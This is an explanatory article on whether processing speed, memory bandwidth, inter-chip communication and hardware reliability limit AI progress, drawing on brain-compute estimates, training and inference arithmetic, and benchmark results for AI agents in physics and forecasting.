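# Processing speed and hardware reliability as limits on the growth of artificial intelligence

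## What it means for hardware to limit artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and developers run the largest of them on many thousands of specialised chips. According to one argument in AI forecasting, machines cannot yet decide as well as people because present hardware is too slow or breaks down too often. On this view, faster, more reliable and more plentiful hardware would bring advanced systems sooner and so shorten AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems of a stated ability will exist.

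Human-level decision-making means choosing at least as well as a competent person would, in the time the task allows. For example, a driving system that correctly decides to brake, but does so two seconds late, has not matched a human driver.

### What the chips do

A processor carries out instructions, mostly arithmetic, on numbers it fetches from memory. The processor in a laptop handles a few streams of varied instructions quickly. An accelerator, the kind of chip that AI runs on, does simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. That suits AI because a model is mostly a long list of numbers, its parameters, which the chip multiplies by the input and adds up. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips for video games.

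Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they rate a chip by how many it does per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Because chips differ, analysts often convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply it. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

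Training a model, which is a separate job from using it, means fitting its parameters to data. For a language model the data is text, split into tokens of roughly three quarters of an English word each. The chips compute the model's prediction of each next token, compare it with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates the work with a common rule of thumb, six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 running at its peak would need 200 years to do this.

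Developers train large AI models on clusters, which are thousands of chips on one fast network. Each chip does its share of a step, and then the chips exchange results. Large runs usually rely on synchronous training, in which every chip must finish each step before any chip can begin the next, so one slow chip delays the rest and one failed chip can stop them all. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can restart. How often they need one depends on the number of chips and on the failure rate, the expected number of failures per chip per hour (its inverse is the mean time between failures). Effective training time is the share of a run's clock time that advances the model, excluding stoppages and repeated work.

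Inference is running the finished model. Patel and Singh divide it into two phases. During prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each token they read the parameters from memory again, along with a cache of intermediate results from the text so far. Fetching this data takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed of decode depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units.

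### Why "processor speed" is ambiguous

Buyers once judged a processor by its clock rate, the number of times per second that its circuits step forward. Even then, clock rate could be misleading, because different valid measures of speed can give very different results. The computer architect David Patterson compared Intel's 80286, a chip of the early 1980s, with the Pentium 4 of 2001. Clock rate had risen 120-fold and peak instructions per second had risen 2,250-fold, but the time for one simple operation had improved only about 20-fold.

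Clock rates then flattened, though sources differ on when. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), a database of 790 processors, shows frequencies stagnating from 2000, while The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the halt in 2007. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that performance on standard test programs grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and more slowly afterwards.

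Clock speeds stopped rising because of power limits. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, each generation of chips used to have twice as many transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, and get 2.8 times as many switching events out of a unit of energy. At constant power, the clock could therefore run 2.8 ÷ 2 = 1.4 times faster. Once the energy gain per generation fell to a factor of 2, the clock could run no faster than before at the same power (2 ÷ 2 = 1). The Shape of Code explains that the gain fell because designers had trouble getting the voltage below one volt and because current leaked through insulating layers only a few atoms thick.

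Transistor counts still kept growing, and designers used the new transistors for parallel work. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2018), expected them to go into more cores, which are separate processors on one chip. Accelerators take parallelism much further, and they have also gained from lower numerical precision and specialised circuits. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the number of bits in each number doubles the throughput. Specialised circuits such as Nvidia's tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers together. In Epoch AI's hardware data, an H100 does 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 9.9 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers in its tensor cores, and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit integers, about thirty times the 32-bit rate. Lower precision and tensor cores together account for about half of the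 improvement in chip performance since they were introduced. Epoch AI still measures performance growth of 36% a year when the format is fixed at 16 bits.

For AI, the more important distinction is between throughput and latency. Throughput is how much work a system completes per second, counting everything it does in parallel. Latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish.

Suppose the chips in a server running Llama 2 70B can together read 14 trillion bytes per second from memory, and that reading memory takes up nearly all the time. By Patel and Singh's figures, the parameters fill 140 gigabytes, and a user 4,000 tokens into a conversation adds a cache of 1.3 gigabytes. A lone user then gets a token every 10 milliseconds and a 400-token answer in four seconds. If 50 people use the server at once, each step reads the parameters once for everybody, plus 50 caches. That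 is about 205 gigabytes, which takes just under 15 milliseconds to read. Throughput rises from 100 tokens per second to 3,400, but each user waits almost six seconds for an answer of the same length. A second server could take on 50 more people and double the throughput, but it wouldn't make anyone's answer arrive earlier.

Faster arithmetic would not help a single user. One token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which four H100s could in principle finish in 35 microseconds, but reading the model's weights from memory takes 10 milliseconds. This is why Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, warn that "speed" is not a single number. Global growth also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that global capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

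### The argument in four steps

With these terms the claim about hardware can take a form that measurements could confirm or refute:

1. Human-level decision-making needs a certain computing power, response speed and reliability.
2. Present hardware falls short on at least one of them.
3. So hardware limits the present growth of AI.
4. So better hardware would bring advanced systems sooner.

Premise 1 is safe as long as it includes no figure, because any machine needs some processing speed and some reliability. Proposed figures usually come from estimates of the brain's computing power. A system that matched competent people at the task on less hardware than the stated minimum would refute such a figure. Confirming one is much harder, because the minimum depends on the algorithm. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from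 better algorithms. An algorithm that does the same job with half the operations doubles effective compute on the same chips. A system may therefore fail on a given amount of hardware because nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

Testing premise 2 means comparing what the task requires with what hardware delivers in operations per second, latency on the task, and the rate of failures and errors. A clear shortfall in any one of these confirms the premise, while refuting it requires the hardware to meet all three requirements. The simplest refutation is a machine that already does the task. The figures should come from actual use, because peak ratings overstate what a chip delivers. In December 2025 Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and that inference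 is often in single digits. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents this as headroom that better software could unlock, and some of it surely is. But the server example shows that arithmetic units can also sit idle because memory cannot supply data fast enough, which is still a hardware limit.

Step 3 does not follow from a shortfall alone, because progress also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most while the others stay fixed. Identifying it requires an experiment that varies one input at a time, which real projects rarely do. In 2024 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, began building agents that repair software. By his account, the bottleneck was first the software around the model and later the training data. But his team had only 32 GPUs and very few people, too little to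 run tests on the data it generated, so it had to find a method that worked with unchecked examples. In this case, the shortage of chips contributed to the shortage of data.

Step 4 also assumes that better hardware is on its way and that hardware will stay the binding constraint long enough for the gain to count. The relevant measurement is how many months a stated improvement would move a date. Dettmers accepts that hardware sets the limit but rejects the hopeful conclusion. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that features such as tensor cores and shorter number formats were one-off gains. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do everything a person can.) The claim about performance per cost looks wrong. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance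 each year since 2023. His case on number formats is better, since they have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI also sees little or no room left there.

### Impossible, slower or dearer

"Limit" can mean that hardware makes a result impossible, that it makes the result slower to reach, or that it makes it dearer.

Hardware limits rarely make something strictly impossible, and those that do mostly concern latency. Patterson's article *Latency Lags Bandwith* (2004) gives the example of a computer 300 metres away, which no message can reach in less than a microsecond, however much is spent, because nothing travels faster than light. In training, less hardware means a longer wait for the same model. At 20% of peak, 10,000 H100s would train Llama 3 70B in a little over five weeks, and 5,000 would take ten and a half weeks.

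*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* raises the possibility that controlling robots in real time might take 10,000 high-end GPUs per robot. At the H100's release price of $34,000 and around 1,000 watts per chip, each robot would need $340 million of GPUs and about ten megawatts of power. A laboratory could build one to show that it works, but no one would staff a warehouse with them.

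Slow hardware can make a task impossible if the task has a deadline. The National Research Council points out that a forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if the computer needs 24 hours to produce it but valuable if it needs 12. The definition of human-level decision-making also includes a deadline, so slow hardware can make a decision in traffic impossible but only delay one about a pension fund.

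The four-step argument is easy to overstate because it can switch between these meanings. Premises 1 and 2 sound like claims that the task is impossible because the machine lacks something it needs, but much of the evidence people offer concerns time and money. If human-level decisions are merely expensive on present chips, somebody with a large enough budget can have them now, and cheaper hardware would change how widely people use such systems more than when the first one is built.

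### Reliable chips and reliable behaviour

A chip is reliable if it keeps running and returns the correct result of each operation. A model running on reliable chips can still behave unreliably, meaning that it makes bad decisions, because its parameters can encode mistakes even when the chips carry out every operation correctly.

Dettmers's early work on coding agents illustrates how a model's performance can improve without any change to the hardware. He started with a small model of 8 billion parameters that solved essentially none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which a model must fix bugs reported in real software projects. The model was bad at copying. It would call a function by a slightly wrong name, get nothing back, and try something else. Dettmers added software that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, which raised the success rate to 7%. Ensuring that the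 model's commands always had a closing tag raised it to 14%, and further changes of this sort raised it to 24%.

A list of AI errors, however long, is therefore not evidence for premise 2, because more reliable chips remove only the errors that chips cause. More computing power might still improve behaviour by letting developers train larger models, and Dettmers notes that the leading commercial models of the time were excellent at copying. But that improvement would come from capacity, so it belongs under computing power in the argument.

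Faulty hardware can also corrupt a model's output without raising an error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. The result may look just like an ordinary mistake by the model. Repeating the computation on a different chip with the same random numbers helps to tell them apart, because an error caused by a faulty chip should vanish, while one caused by the model's parameters should return. It may take several reruns, because even working chips can differ slightly in how they round, and a small difference early in an answer sometimes changes the rest of it.

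## Whether today's chips match the computing power of the brain

The usual benchmark for whether chips have enough raw computing power is the human brain, since it already does everything a competent person can. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviews the evidence at length. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

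Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. That amount may be well above the minimum needed. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks will do, though a better design might need far fewer. An estimate of this kind can therefore show that present chips have enough power, but not that they have too little.

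### Counting the brain's signals

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. When the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

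Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts these events and estimates how many FLOP it takes to model each one. The method assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the chemistry.

Each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, and that each spike arriving at a synapse requires 1 to 100 FLOP. These figures give a range from 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

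Carlsmith bases the average firing rate mainly on the brain's energy use. The rate may look low, because some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second. But in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from live animals often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells.

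The lower figure of 1 FLOP per spike covers only adding the strength of the synapse to the neuron's voltage. The higher figure allows for complications, such as the way a spike's effect builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds, which takes 40 FLOP to model according to one earlier estimate.

A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. The computation this takes may be significant even though neurons are far fewer than synapses, because a simulation may have to update every neuron at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. A simple model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per simulated millisecond, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the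 Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. He guesses, with less confidence, that the computation needed for learning falls within the same range.

Earlier estimates used much the same multiplication and were often higher. The table compares Carlsmith's inputs with those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and those of Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a 2008 study of what emulating a whole brain would require.

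| Estimate | Synapses | Updates per second | Operations per update | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper bound) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 (network of spiking neurons) | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10 | 10¹⁸ |

Most of the disagreement is in the third column. At one update per second, Kurzweil's 1999 figures would give 10¹⁴, well inside Carlsmith's range. Sandberg and Bostrom's method updates every synapse each millisecond, including the great majority where nothing has happened. (Their inputs actually multiply to 10¹⁹, as Carlsmith points out.) Counting only spikes, at one per second, would have given them 10¹⁶.

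Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain at other levels of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. The estimates rise with the amount of biological detail the simulation copies. That detail matters a great deal for reproducing a particular brain, but much less for building a machine that makes equally good decisions.

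### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by finding a part of it whose job a computer could do and scaling up, rather than by counting synapses. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Moravec chose the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He estimated that the retina performs 10⁹ calculations per second and that the whole brain performs 100,000 times as many, or 10¹⁴.

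Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), puts the factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain at 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Moravec also assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also does other things, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling those figures up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

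A second estimate is based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then supposes that fully human accuracy would take 100 times more, 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. He calls these two guesses "very made-up", which seems fair. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by that fraction of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. With other guesses, his estimates range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

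The limit method uses physics to estimate a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases eight bits, that allows roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the circuits that chips now use for multiplication, the figure falls to about 10¹⁹. The ceiling isn't strict, because the brain may not work in steps that resemble FLOP, and computation can in theory be done with very few erasures. Several of the experts were nevertheless confident that the real requirement is far lower.

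The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, starts from how much information the brain moves around. The research group AI Impacts estimated that 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses each second. It found that eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each comparable signal they could carry per second, which would put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the brain communicates no better than a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The AI Impacts figure is weaker support than it looks, because it multiplies much the same spike count as the mechanistic method uses by a ratio that reflects how engineers build supercomputers.

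Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He didn't choose the experts he consulted as a representative sample, and he suspects that those willing to talk to him leaned towards lower figures. But he estimates only the computing power needed to do things the brain's way, and other ways may need less.

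### One chip beside one brain

An H100's peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s equals Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. The chip draws 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts, but the energy comparison depends on that estimate. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, one H100 could run a hundred such systems at 7 watts each, making it more efficient than the brain. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching one brain needs a hundred H100s and 70 kilowatts.

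At a more realistic 20% of peak, a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes five chips and 3.5 kilowatts, about as much as an electric oven. At that rate, the top of the mechanistic range takes only 500 chips. A requirement of 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million H100s running at their peak, or five million at 20%, and the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million. By these estimates, present hardware can do enough arithmetic unless the true requirement is near 10²¹ FLOP/s, a level to which Carlsmith gives a probability of less than 10%. Below that level, the difference in energy use affects only the cost.

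Computers had reached this point before Carlsmith wrote. In 2020 a V100 did 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku did 4 × 10¹⁷ and cost about $1 billion. Fugaku was 400 times faster than his central estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to make it work as well as a competent person.

### Complex neurons, memory and training

Some neuroscientists think that simple models leave out much of what a neuron does. Signals reach a neuron through dendrites, branching fibres that can produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed a network seven layers deep. Carlsmith estimates that this network uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate,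 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or two million H100s running at their peak.

There are good reasons to think that is an overestimate. The network had to match the neuron's voltage and spike timing very precisely, which the brain's work may not require. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. When they removed the currents that pass through one type of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Predicting a system's behavior can also take far more computation than the system could be used to perform. For example, meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though no one could use a hurricane to do calculations.

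Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the shape of dendrites also limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a model neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each, then applies a further step that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own further step before the results are combined and put through the final one, the total is 1,120. A tree cannot have more branches than inputs, so even extreme branching would raise the total only about elevenfold. But this comparison assumes that both models process every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only the computation for spikes, and if a model also had to update 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron every millisecond, the total could rise by a similar factor. He regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty about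 how much computation a model of a neuron's firing needs, which seems fair.

Attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans* have been held back by a lack of knowledge about what its neurons do, rather than by a lack of computing power. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, simulating all of them would take 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of what an H100 can do. Yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

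Another objection is that FLOP/s leaves out memory and wiring, and one chip does fall short of a brain once these are counted. Carlsmith assumes that there is enough of both. If each synapse stores five bits, in line with one measurement he cites, the brain's synapses hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a synapse-by-synapse copy of the brain would fill roughly 800 to 8,000 of them. At the H100's release price, those chips would cost between $27 million and $270 million, and they would have to exchange signals over a network much slower than the connections inside a chip. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses in his own brain simulation, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step.

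Developers already run clusters larger than that, so the memory needed to copy a brain is expensive but obtainable. A machine also doesn't have to copy the brain to decide as well as a person. The parameters of Llama 2 70B fill 140 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of what the synapses would need. Only testing can show whether a model that small can do a given task.

The objection Carlsmith stresses most is that enough computing power to run a capable system may be far too little to create one. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. Training Llama 3 70B took as much arithmetic as the finished model would need to write 45 trillion tokens. This explains how Fugaku could have computing power to spare but no suitable program to run. It also means that hardware may have delayed capable systems by limiting what developers could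 train, even if it was always fast enough to run them. Some forecasters use estimates of the brain's computing power for a separate purpose, to predict when training will become affordable.

### Expert work on present chips

By late 2026, systems already doing demanding work on existing chips also provided good evidence, which does not depend on what neurons turn out to compute.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The problems apply known techniques to new cases, and each has a numerical answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. For example, one requires finding a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions, reworking the equations for four, and solving them numerically. This took one of the physicists behind the original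 paper about a day. A world expert would typically need about a day or less per problem, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

The physicists gave the problems, without hints, to five AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools. Each agent attempted the set twice, once with web search and once without. It ran its calculations on a machine with only two virtual processors and four gigabytes of memory. Most problems had a time limit of eight hours.

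| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost of the run with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation to fit a given curve and which none of the agents solved. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists about several other apparent mistakes and found that the errors were in the specialists' own solutions.

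The exact scores call for some caution, though the limitations below come nowhere near explaining a result of 49 out of 50. Each agent did only one run per condition, so differences of a few problems mean little. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which might have leaked answers. The human side of the comparison is an estimate of how long experts would take, since no group of physicists sat the same test.

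GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost $2.33 per problem. OpenAI's price may not cover its costs, but even at ten times the price, the computing would cost much less than a day of an expert's time. Spending more didn't reliably produce better answers. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems, while GLM 5.3 cost more than either at list price and solved fewer than half. The large differences in score come from the models, as one would expect if hardware has enough power to run a good one.

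Many decisions lack the definite answers that physics problems have. Forecasting is closer to ordinary judgement because forecasters have to weigh incomplete evidence and estimate how likely something is. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' combined forecast beat the bots' by 0.26 points per question.

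On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave to what happened and q is the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals had said 50%, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots said 49.9%, and the bots' score of −20 in the second quarter of 2025 would mean that they said 41%.

A tie in one season doesn't prove equal skill. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be somewhat better. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot. But a gap of 20 points is well outside that margin, and the bots had closed nearly all of it by the spring of 2026. The computing power a dollar could buy grew by perhaps only 50% over that year, so a shortage of power to run the bots seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Using more bots didn't help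 either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the benchmark's questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, can be answered from sports or climate databases. The company's clients, by contrast, bring it new geopolitical situations and problems with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the matter, but its objection to what the test covers is reasonable.

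### Decisions outside the tests

In both tests, someone else had chosen the question. Choosing the question is much of the skill in real decisions, and Chandra and colleagues found the agents weaker at it. When asked for new research problems, the agents dwelt on details a physicist would find uninteresting. They were also poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard. These are the physicists' impressions, and they say others may have had different experiences.

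The physics test also scored only the final number. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, examines derivations because a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. The difference matters to a decision-maker whenever the reasoning has to apply to a new case.

Forecasting has a similar gap between predicting and deciding. Someone choosing between two policies needs to know what would happen under each, but only one will be tried. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as an open challenge. Neither test required anyone to act on a forecast, negotiate with other people, control a machine or answer within seconds.

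## How quickly a machine can reach a decision

A machine with enough computing power to solve a problem may still answer too late to be useful. Most of the physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved had a time limit of eight hours, but a driver who sees a child step into the road has about a second to react.

A language model's delay is roughly the time to process the prompt, plus the number of tokens it writes multiplied by the time per token, plus any wait for tools such as a web search. Writing the tokens usually takes longest, because current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper *Inference economics of language models*, 10 tokens per second used to be fast enough, because people read at about that speed. At that speed, a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens would take more than eight minutes to reach its answer.

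### Why each token waits on memory

A language model writes one token at a time, because each depends on all the earlier ones, and for each token the chips read the model's active parameters from memory again. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and those are the active ones.) This sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. If a model has 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, the chip needs 30 milliseconds to read them for each token, so it can produce at most 33 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take only a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's 8-bit peak. The model would not fit in the memory of a single H100, but eight H100s can each hold an eighth of it and read their shares at the same time, which cuts the reading time to 3.7 milliseconds and raises the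 limit to about 270 tokens per second.

Batching, or serving several users at once, lets them share each read. The longer paper, *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), works out how far a provider should take this. Each extra user adds arithmetic, and on an H100 with one-byte parameters, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at 2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 3.35 × 10¹²), or about 300 users. Up to that point, adding users lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down, but beyond it, everyone waits longer with no further savings. The calculation leaves out each user's cache, so with long conversations the delays start at fewer users, as they did in the Llama 2 example.

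### Delays between chips

If reading were the only delay, a thousand H100s could produce 33,000 tokens per second for one user. But the chips also have to exchange results. A model processes text in successive layers, and when several chips share a layer, each computes only part of the result. They must combine the parts before continuing. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer.

In the simplest version of his model, a message between neighbouring chips takes one microsecond, and an exchange takes 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds, where N is the total number of chips. The formula uses √N because only about √N chips take part in each exchange when the work is divided in the best way. The table applies this formula to the 100-billion-parameter model, assuming it has 80 layers and so needs 320 exchanges per token.

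| H100s | Reading memory | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 ms | none | 33 |
| 8 | 3.7 ms | 1.2 ms | about 200 |
| 21 | 1.4 ms | 2.3 ms | about 270 |
| 64 | 0.5 ms | 4.5 ms | about 200 |

Sixty-four chips are no faster than eight, because they spend nearly all their time exchanging data. Under these assumptions, speed peaks with 21 H100s, at roughly 270 tokens per second for one user. Real delays are longer. In the full version of Erdil's model, starting an exchange takes about 7 microseconds, starting each multiplication takes another 4, and memory delivers only 75% of its rated bandwidth. With those figures, eight chips would produce about 110 tokens per second.

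Even the simple version fits actual services fairly well. It gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, and the fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs in 2024 reached about 150. Providers have reasons to stay below the maximum, since the last gains in speed are expensive.

The simple version also shows which hardware improvements would help. If a provider always uses the best number of chips, the time per token is approximately

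3 × ∛(D² × R)

where R is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and D is the number of exchanges multiplied by the delay between neighbouring chips. Doubling memory bandwidth halves R, which makes generation only 26% faster. Halving the delay between chips makes it 59% faster. Peak arithmetic doesn't appear in the formula at all. By Erdil's estimates, the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens per second on the V100 to 152 on the H100, a gain of 45%, while peak arithmetic grew about tenfold.

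Memory is the main limit on speed for one chip or a small server, while communication between chips matters more in the fastest services. Erdil's estimates differ from those in *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) mainly over how far engineers can reduce the communication delay. *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of speed limits by researchers at Nvidia, uses a similar formula but assumes that an exchange among more than 16 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, which some specialised chips have achieved. In Erdil's full model, an exchange takes about 9 microseconds among eight chips in a single server, and longer in larger groups.

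With the shorter delay, 128 chips with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth each could run Llama 3 405B at 776 tokens per second. If an exchange took 10 microseconds, the same formula would give about 220. Erdil's own maximum for a model of this size is 122, on 48 H100s. Davies and colleagues leave out software overheads, so their figures are best read as upper limits that providers might approach with a lot of engineering. They find that faster memory would raise the limit to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second, even with a context of 128,000 tokens. They think hardware alone will not be enough to exceed 10,000 tokens per second, and that developers would need smaller models, shorter contexts, or ways to produce several tokens at a time.

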